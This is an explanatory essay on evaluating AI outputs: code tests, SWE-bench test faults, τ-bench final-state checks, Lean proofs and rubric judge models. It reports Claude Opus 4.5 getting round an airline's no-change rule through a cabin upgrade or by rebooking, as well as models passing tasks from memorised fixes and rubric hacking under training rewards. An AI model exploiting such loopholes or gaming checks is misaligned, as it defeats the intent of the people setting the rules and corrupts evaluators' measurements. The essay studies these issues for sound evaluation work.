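A tester can look in the source for evidence that a summary's claim is supported. People argue over inference and rounding, but they can point to a passage, and the tester can settle many of the arguments with a general rule. When they disagree about whether a detail is important enough to include, there may be no passage to point to. The news item gives the cost and the bus route one short sentence or clause each, and nothing in it shows which one a reader needs.

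Liu and colleagues had people judge the same summaries in different ways. Ratings made without seeing a reference summary had almost no correlation with scores based on a reference. They did track the annotators' general preferences, which leaned toward longer summaries. So asking people directly which summary is best doesn't reliably show which one covers the content a reference writer chose, and neither method is obviously the right one.

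When someone can decide which facts matter, checking coverage is about as easy as checking support. The transit agency's rule about the replacement route becomes a list of one required claim, "buses will use King Street". If the agency later decides that passengers also need to know how long the detour will last, Summary B no longer passes, and a new summary must include both facts.

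## Testing generated code and final states by running them

Code seems easy to check because a tester can run a program and see what it does, whereas a person or a model has to interpret a summary to check it.

Suppose the city's website needs a function that takes the month when a closure starts and its length in months, and returns the month when the road reopens. Mill Bridge closes in March (month 3) for eleven months, so the function should return 2, for February. A model offers three versions:

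```python
def reopens_a(start, length):
    return (start + length - 1) % 12 + 1

def reopens_b(start, length):
    month = start
    for _ in range(length):
        month = 1 if month == 12 else month + 1
    return month

def reopens_c(start, length):
    return (start + length) % 12
```

The % sign gives the remainder after a division. Version A does the arithmetic in one step, while version B moves through the calendar a month at a time. They look very different but always return the same month. Version C looks much more like A, but for a nine-month closure from March, it returns 0 instead of 12.

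A similarity score would struggle here, as it did with the summaries. Two one-line tests are enough:

```python
assert reopens(3, 11) == 2
assert reopens(3, 9) == 12
```

Each line raises an error if the function returns anything else. Versions A and B pass both tests. Because the tests check only what the function returns, they would also accept a correct version that nobody has thought of yet. Version C passes the first test but fails the second, so a tester who tried only the Mill Bridge closure would have accepted it.

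Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for testing generated code by running it instead of comparing it with a reference program. They wrote the 164 problems in HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and ran the generated programs in a sealed-off environment to contain any damage. They also calculated BLEU scores against the reference programs, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

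### At least one success, or every time

A programmer with a good set of tests can ask a model for several programs and keep one that passes. The usual measure of how well this works is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Generating exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this over the problems:

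pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

As before, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 are correct. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain only wrong programs, so pass@2 = 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)<sup>2</sup> gives 0.51, which is slightly too low because it allows for picking the same wrong program twice.

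Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs is correct, even if a user couldn't tell which one. A further-trained version of Codex wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 attempts. When the researchers picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. A user without tests would get a result closer to the lower figure.

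For a customer service agent, one success in several attempts isn't good enough, because each customer gets only one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Humanity's First Exam* applies this formula to each question. For the 10 programs above, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.42, while its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 0.98.

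In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated on certain tasks, as in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

HumanEval problems are small and self-contained, but most programming work involves changing a large existing program. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from real examples of such changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. A developer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program.

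The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and required at least one to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. It doesn't see the tests that will grade it. The grading program then does roughly this:

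```
resolved = (patch_applies
            and all(tests that failed before the human fix now pass)
            and all(tests that passed before the human fix still pass))
```

The "failed before" tests check that the patch fixes the problem. The "passed before" tests, about 50 in a typical task, check that it doesn't break anything else. The patch can differ completely from the human-written one.

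At first, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. Some tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard test of coding ability. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the top score rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

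The tests come from the same pull request as the human fix. Its author wrote them to confirm that this fix worked and had no reason to make them accept every other working fix.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

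| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests cover features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task comes from Pylint, a Python tool that includes a program for drawing diagrams of code. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to declare what kind of value a variable holds. For the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

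The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports it. If a model fixes the diagrams with a function called `read_type_hint`, or without adding a function at all, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in that file, and the grading program marks the fix as a failure.

The other main fault is that some tests check for behavior the task description doesn't mention. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three problems with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

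Models can sometimes pass such tests because their training data included the answer. The projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, which used the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not explicitly requested in the description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django's developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

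This makes the 97% score harder to interpret. The faults affected 82 of the 138 audited tasks. If the 97% covers all 500 tasks with their original tests, the system failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. The system may have remembered the unstated details or inferred them from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too harsh on some of the tests.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 (27.4% of the benchmark), while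 engineers in a separate review confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

Some of these faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

Both audits began with tasks that already looked suspicious, whereas *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined every task in both benchmarks. It gave two judge models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description would pass. A task counted as overspecified when both models answered no. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35%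 of those in Pro.

In one flagged task, a date-selection form crashed when someone entered an enormous year. According to the issue, the form only had to stop crashing, but the test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0". A developer could reasonably have returned whatever the user typed instead, since the form already did that with other invalid dates.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one. The 61% is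 therefore an upper bound on the share of patches that were wrongly rejected, but the gap between the two figures suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct.

### Fixes that pass but wouldn't be merged

Tests can also be too weak, as the first Mill Bridge test was. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of Verified. It added tests for code that the originals didn't reach, and others designed to catch plausible but wrong patches. The new tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 systems' previously passing patches, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If some of the new tests are too strict, the true share of wrong patches is lower.

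Maintainers care about more than whether a patch passes tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models, covering 95 of its tasks. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, and asked them to decide whether to merge it as they normally would.

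METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Some of the rejections may reflect changed standards or the conditions of the study, in which maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which reasonable maintainers differ.

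To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 35 percentage points lower with maintainers' decisions than with the tests before this adjustment, and still about 24 points lower after it.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false acceptances by the tests. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. These are false acceptances if the requirement is "ready to merge" but not if it is "fixes the bug". Tests that only run the code are poorly suited to checking style, so testers often add a rubric for it.

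METR does not claim that this was the best the models could do. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well write code that maintainers like better. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

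### Reconciling the error rates

METR also checked for false rejections by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's 59.4% measures something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks with faulty tests or descriptions | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% |
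| OpenAI | The same faulty tasks | All 500 tasks in Verified | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks with overspecified tests | All 500 tasks in Verified | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Failed patches that pass loosened tests | 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks | At most 61% |
| METR | Issues with a valid patch that failed | 27 issues | 3.7% |

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16% of all 500, which is not far from Aggarwal and Hu's 23%. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

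METR counted patches that maintainers would have merged. A task can have an unfair test without producing such a patch, because the patches that fail the test may also be wrong or badly written. METR also didn't choose its 31 patches at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 18%.

Unfair tests, like errors in an answer key, cause a larger share of a strong model's failures than of a weak one's. The top 30 systems in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved 88% of the unflagged tasks on average, but only 31% of the flagged ones.

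A tester can't tell whether a failed patch is really wrong just by looking up a general error rate. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. That hardly mattered when models solved 2% of the tasks, but the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Checking the final state

An agent that books flights or organizes files may produce no code to test, but it leaves behind files or records that a test can inspect. Anthropic distinguishes what the agent says from the outcome. If an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

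τ-bench grades customer service agents largely this way. In one task, a model plays a shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The store's rules allow only one of these, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can go any way it likes.

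The check is simple because Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state would be acceptable, which in effect gave an open-ended task a single label, as in classification. This took a lot of work. If the shopper's instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the shopper might choose a different one each time, and the final database would differ. To find ambiguities like this, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates.

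The final state can be right even when the agent did something wrong. The store's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before returning an item, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that matching the final state may be necessary but not sufficient.

An agent can also pass by doing nothing. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks involve requests that the rules forbid, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than a GPT-4o agent did. Running a do-nothing agent before any real one would reveal this problem with little effort. Zhu and colleagues also advise testers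 to include every state that a successful agent could reach, and to check that parts of the system unrelated to the task haven't changed.

Listing every acceptable state is difficult because agents find routes that the tester didn't foresee. In an airline task from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, a distressed customer wants to move a flight by two days. The customer has a basic economy ticket, and the airline's policy doesn't allow changes to those flights, so the benchmark expects a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes what its model did instead:

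1. It noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy.
2. It planned to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, at extra cost.
3. The ticket would then no longer be basic economy, so the policy would allow a change of flight.

The benchmark scored this as a failure. Whether that was a false rejection depends on what the airline wanted. Anthropic's announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but the model's system card, a technical document, says the policy was designed to prevent this outcome. The model had followed the policy's wording but not its apparent intent. In other tasks, it got around the rule by canceling the booking and making a new one.

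A better check can't settle this, because the written policy permits what its writers apparently meant to forbid. Someone at the airline would have to say whether they want the rule as written or as intended. When Anthropic's researchers stated that the policy was meant to rule out any path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% on their corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults.

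Checks on files can also require details that the task doesn't specify. The Terminal-Bench check required a script to be in a particular folder, just as the Pylint test required a particular function name. The expected value can also be too exact. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, one check rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on this benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup.

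Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, because a fixed list of steps would reject many good solutions. That seems right as a default, but some steps, like getting the customer's confirmation, are part of the requirement. A tester can check those separately in the record of the conversation. Anthropic also suggests that if a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts (a pass@100 of 0%), the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable.

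### Computer-checked proofs

Tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. By contrast, for a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind project that collects research problems in Lean, counts a problem as solved only if the kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses no forbidden shortcut, such as `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

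The kernel accepts any valid proof, including one that no mathematician would have thought of. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, so false acceptances are about as rare as they get in any check of open-ended output. The kernel can't check a proof written in English until someone translates it into formal language.

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the informal proof it was translated from was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean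 had accepted the result might have thought the original proof was correct.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four more derivatives of a function than it bounds. The closest estimate in the Lean version requires five more and reaches its result by a somewhat different calculation. The Lean proof stands by itself, so the theorem is still proved. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs its own review, but they don't say it is wrong.

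The remaining question is whether the formal statement says what people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily it can go wrong, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A closed interval, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, is a compact set. The theorem says, roughly, that a continuous curve over that interval has a highest point. Here are three versions in words:

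| Formal version | Is it true? | Does it say what was meant? |
|---|---|---|
| If the set isn't empty, some point is at least as high as every other | Yes | Yes |
| Some point is at least as high as every other, even if the set is empty | No, an empty set has no points | No |
| If the set isn't empty, then for every point, some point is at least as high | Yes, trivially, because each point is as high as itself | No |

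Lean accepts all three as properly written statements. Nobody can prove the second, so a mathematician would probably notice the mistake eventually. The third is more dangerous because a model could prove it in one line, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof even though the statement has nothing to do with the theorem.

Such mistakes are common even among experts. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 of them in a collection that now has 7,559 statements. In one case, the formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős included an unintended assumption, but an AI system's proof did not use it and so still solved the intended problem. In another case, people formalizing an Erdős problem discovered that the original question was itself missing several conditions.

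To find these errors, the project's contributors prove simple facts about each new definition, since a definition that gets easy cases wrong can't be trusted on harder ones. They also run AI provers on the whole collection, because a suspiciously easy proof or disproof often means that the statement is wrong.

Repeated failure to prove a statement can also be a sign that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent working on a library of statistical theory. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

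For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a formal statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation. Contributors had written the statement before OpenAI announced the proof, so there is little reason to worry that OpenAI chose a convenient wording. Similarly, a person labels the emails before a spam filter runs. A mathematician who wants to verify the result can read the statement and its definitions and let the kernel check the proof.

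## Scoring with a rubric and a judge model

The Lean kernel can check a proof because someone has written an exact statement of what it must prove. A transit agency that wants its summaries to be "easy to follow at a bus stop" has no such statement, and a program can't search for every wording that would qualify because there are too many. But an editor can usually tell whether a summary qualifies, and so can many language models.

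To use that ability in a check, a tester writes a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. The tester can also ask a model to write the criteria.

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the evaluation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric holistic if it asks for one overall judgment, such as a score out of ten for a summary. An analytic rubric asks for separate scores for qualities like clarity and completeness. An atomic rubric asks only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the summary says where the buses will go.

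### A rubric for the bridge summary

Here is an atomic rubric that the transit agency might write for its passengers, with the marks a careful judge would probably give:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Mill Bridge will close | 3 | met | met | met |
| Tells bus passengers how their route will change | 4 | not met | met | not met |
| Gives the correct length of the closure | 2 | met | not met | not met |
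| Is clear on a first reading | 1 | met | met | met |
| Contradicts the news item | −5 | not met | not met | met |
| Total | | 6 | 8 | −1 |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The score is:

- total = the points of all the criteria that the output meets, including penalties
- score = total / the sum of the positive points, limited to the range from 0 to 1

This is the formula in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which introduces an open-source program for grading with rubrics. The positive points here add up to 10, so Summary B scores 8/10, or 0.8. "Mill Bridge is in the news", which passed all six code checks, scores 0.1, which it earns for being clear.

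The score depends heavily on the size of the penalty. "Mill Bridge shuts in March for eleven weeks; buses will use King Street" scores 0.3 under this rubric. With a penalty of 2 points instead of 5, it would score 0.6, the same as Summary A, which has no errors. Some testers therefore use a veto. The medical benchmark in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer no points if it contains a listed safety-critical error.

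Autorubric sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so a favorable verdict on one is less likely to affect the next. The judge can also mark a criterion as one it cannot assess, and the tester decides in advance whether to skip that criterion or count it as failed.

### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of atomic rubrics for medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties. Some conversations came from language models and others from people trying to make a model fail. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation.

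In HealthBench, the model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. GPT-4.1 then grades the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation, such as a fact to include or jargon to avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). If a physician did the grading instead and spent a minute on each criterion, grading one model would take about 800 hours.

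To test whether GPT-4.1 grades as physicians do, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed these data, which contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians' verdicts was 0.709. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and a judge that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

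The 0.709 is reasonable given how often physicians disagree with each other. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between the model and a physician. (These percentages presumably correct for the imbalance in some way, since the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.) Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing context might therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

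HealthBench is still in use, though OpenAI has added a harder version. On the original, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026, and about a third of its examples come from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports these scores:

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
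|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Newer models have scored higher. Vellum, a software company, listed GPT-6 Astra at 63.4%, adjusted for answer length. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results on September 22 because of a misconfigured test, so Vellum's figure may be out of date.

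### When judges agree with experts

A judge model's main advantage is that it accepts wording nobody foresaw. "Buses will use King Street" and "Your bus will go by way of King St. until the bridge reopens" both meet the criterion about the route, and the tester doesn't have to list either. Unlike a similarity score, a judge can also fail Summary C for a single wrong word.

A judge model's agreement with experts can be much higher than on HealthBench. Zhao and colleagues linked every medical claim in their rubrics to a supporting passage in a source. To test their judge, they asked three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics to mark DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 cases based on laboratory reports. The judge's macro-F1 against the physicians' majority vote on 1,296 criteria was 0.930. When the researchers compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to break ties,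 the average macro-F1 was 0.904.

| Type of criterion | Judge | Physicians, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Citing the right evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Making a recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The judge did slightly worse than the physicians only on critical errors, where a mistake would matter most. Zhao and colleagues don't conclude that the judge is better than a physician at judging the use of evidence, because the right verdict there was often ambiguous. All the answers came from one model. Still, this is good evidence that a judge can match experts when the criteria are specific and someone has checked them carefully. The large improvement over HealthBench's 0.709 probably reflects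 both a newer judge and clearer criteria, but the two experiments can't separate these causes.

Some direct evidence suggests that specific criteria help. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked several Qwen models to choose between good and bad answers to HealthBench questions. The models did best with criteria written for the particular question, next best with criteria shared by many questions, and worst with no rubric. Broad criteria often produced ties because both answers passed. The test was fairly easy, because a model had written each bad answer to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. A rubric for the right question would naturally expose such an answer.

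Writing specific criteria for every question takes experts a lot of time. When Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write the criteria instead, the results matched the physicians' rubrics poorly. The criteria improved when the model first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions. Qwen3-14B is small, so a current model might need less help.

Examples can also help the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark students' answers to college chemistry questions against yes-or-no criteria. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of the verdicts, and on 80.7% after it had seen five graded answers. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this kind of grading reached 86.8%, so a tester with thousands of graded answers may not need a large judge.

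### Unstable and lenient ratings

The same judge can give the same answer different scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models rate each answer ten times, with the usual randomness in their output. The most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave theirs 40% to 50% of the time.

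The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 to answers that GPT-4 had ranked below an alternative. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%.

One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each, instead of using the single rating it writes. If the model gives a 40% chance to 7 and a 60% chance to 8, the score is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6. This method gives the same result every time and rarely produces ties. In the experiments, it usually matched or beat ordinary ratings at picking the preferred answer. It works only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities.

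These were overall ratings by models that are now old. A yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for inconsistent judgments, and another test by Rao and Callison-Burch is consistent with this. Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 invented chatbot conversations and matched the stored verdict on factual accuracy, the one yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded scales, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. The researchers point out that one yes-or-no criterion is too few to show that the format caused the difference. Overall, the judge's scores were too high by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

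### Order and length

When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can affect its choice. A tester can detect this by swapping the answers and asking again. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 1,345 pairs in which neither answer should have won. GLM-4-9B chose the same position both times for 766 pairs, or 57%. Qwen3-8B did so for 6%, and three of the other four models never did.

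Mistral-Small-24B, one of those three, still showed order effects. For some pairs, it picked the answer that met more criteria only when that answer came first. Judging each pair in both orders and accepting only the choices that stay the same removes these cases but doubles the number of requests.

Length raises scores for a different reason: a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for short, normal and detailed answers. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers rose from about 500 characters to 1,900, and its score rose too. Qwen3.8-Max's answers also got longer and scored higher. The judge might have marked every criterion correctly, and some of the extra detail was probably useful.

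The bridge rubric has this flaw too, since a copy of the news item would score 1. Adding a criterion against long answers may not be enough if a judge model applies it. In the chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Code can count words exactly, so the agency should keep its 20-word limit as a separate check.

### Which criteria judges disagree on

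Rao and Callison-Burch also used two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to mark reports by three AI research assistants. The reports answered 65 questions about AI research, with 931 criteria in all. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

When the researchers sorted the criteria by keywords, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. This is to be expected, since it is easier to agree on whether a report names four methods than on whether it analyzes their weaknesses well. But the figures only compare two models, so they don't show which was right or how often both were wrong.

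The choice of judge also changed the scores considerably:

| Research assistant | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Claude and Gemini, the two judges, ranked the three assistants in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. A tester who needs only a ranking could use Gemini, which cost five to six times less. But with a pass mark of 0.7, OpenAI's assistant would pass under one judge and fail under the other.

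### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A bad rubric produces bad scores even with a perfect judge. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric problems into nine types, called the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The examples here apply these types to the bridge summary.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Is well written" |
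| Ungrounded verification | "Gives a realistic repair cost", with no figure for the judge to compare |
| Several requirements in one | "Gives the start date, length and cost" |
| Missing criteria | No mention of the bus route in a rubric for passengers |
| Misalignment | "Persuades readers to support the closure" |
| Rigidity | "Contains the words 'eleven months'", which rejects "until next February" |
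| Redundancy | "Names King Street" and "Says which street buses will use" |
| Hackability | "Mentions many details", which a list of trivia would satisfy |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for the vote count and 1 for the closure |

Hackability matters even more when developers use the score as a training reward, because training then reinforces any trick that raises the score without improving the answer.

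Aich and colleagues tested whether a program can recognize these failures. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, damaged them in known ways to make 720 faulty versions, and calculated 17 statistics for each, such as how relevant the criteria were to the task. A simple classifier used the changes in these statistics to identify which of eight kinds of damage each version had, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. However, the comparison favors the classifier, because it had information from both the damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version. Someone checking a new rubric would have no perfect original to compare it with.

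They also report that 10 of the 48 expert rubrics they could score gave more points to the less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 played all five members of the "expert panel" that decided what was essential, so the result shows that the people who wrote the rubrics disagreed with the simulated experts, but not who was right.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied an earlier version of RIFT to HealthBench Professional. By majority vote, five judge models flagged 55.9% of its criteria as misaligned or too rigid. They also found that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the request called for, which isn't surprising because the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation. These rates are rough estimates, because the five models agreed little on which criteria were faulty (average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30). Models used as graders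 agreed much better on whether an answer met a given criterion (0.74 to 0.88).

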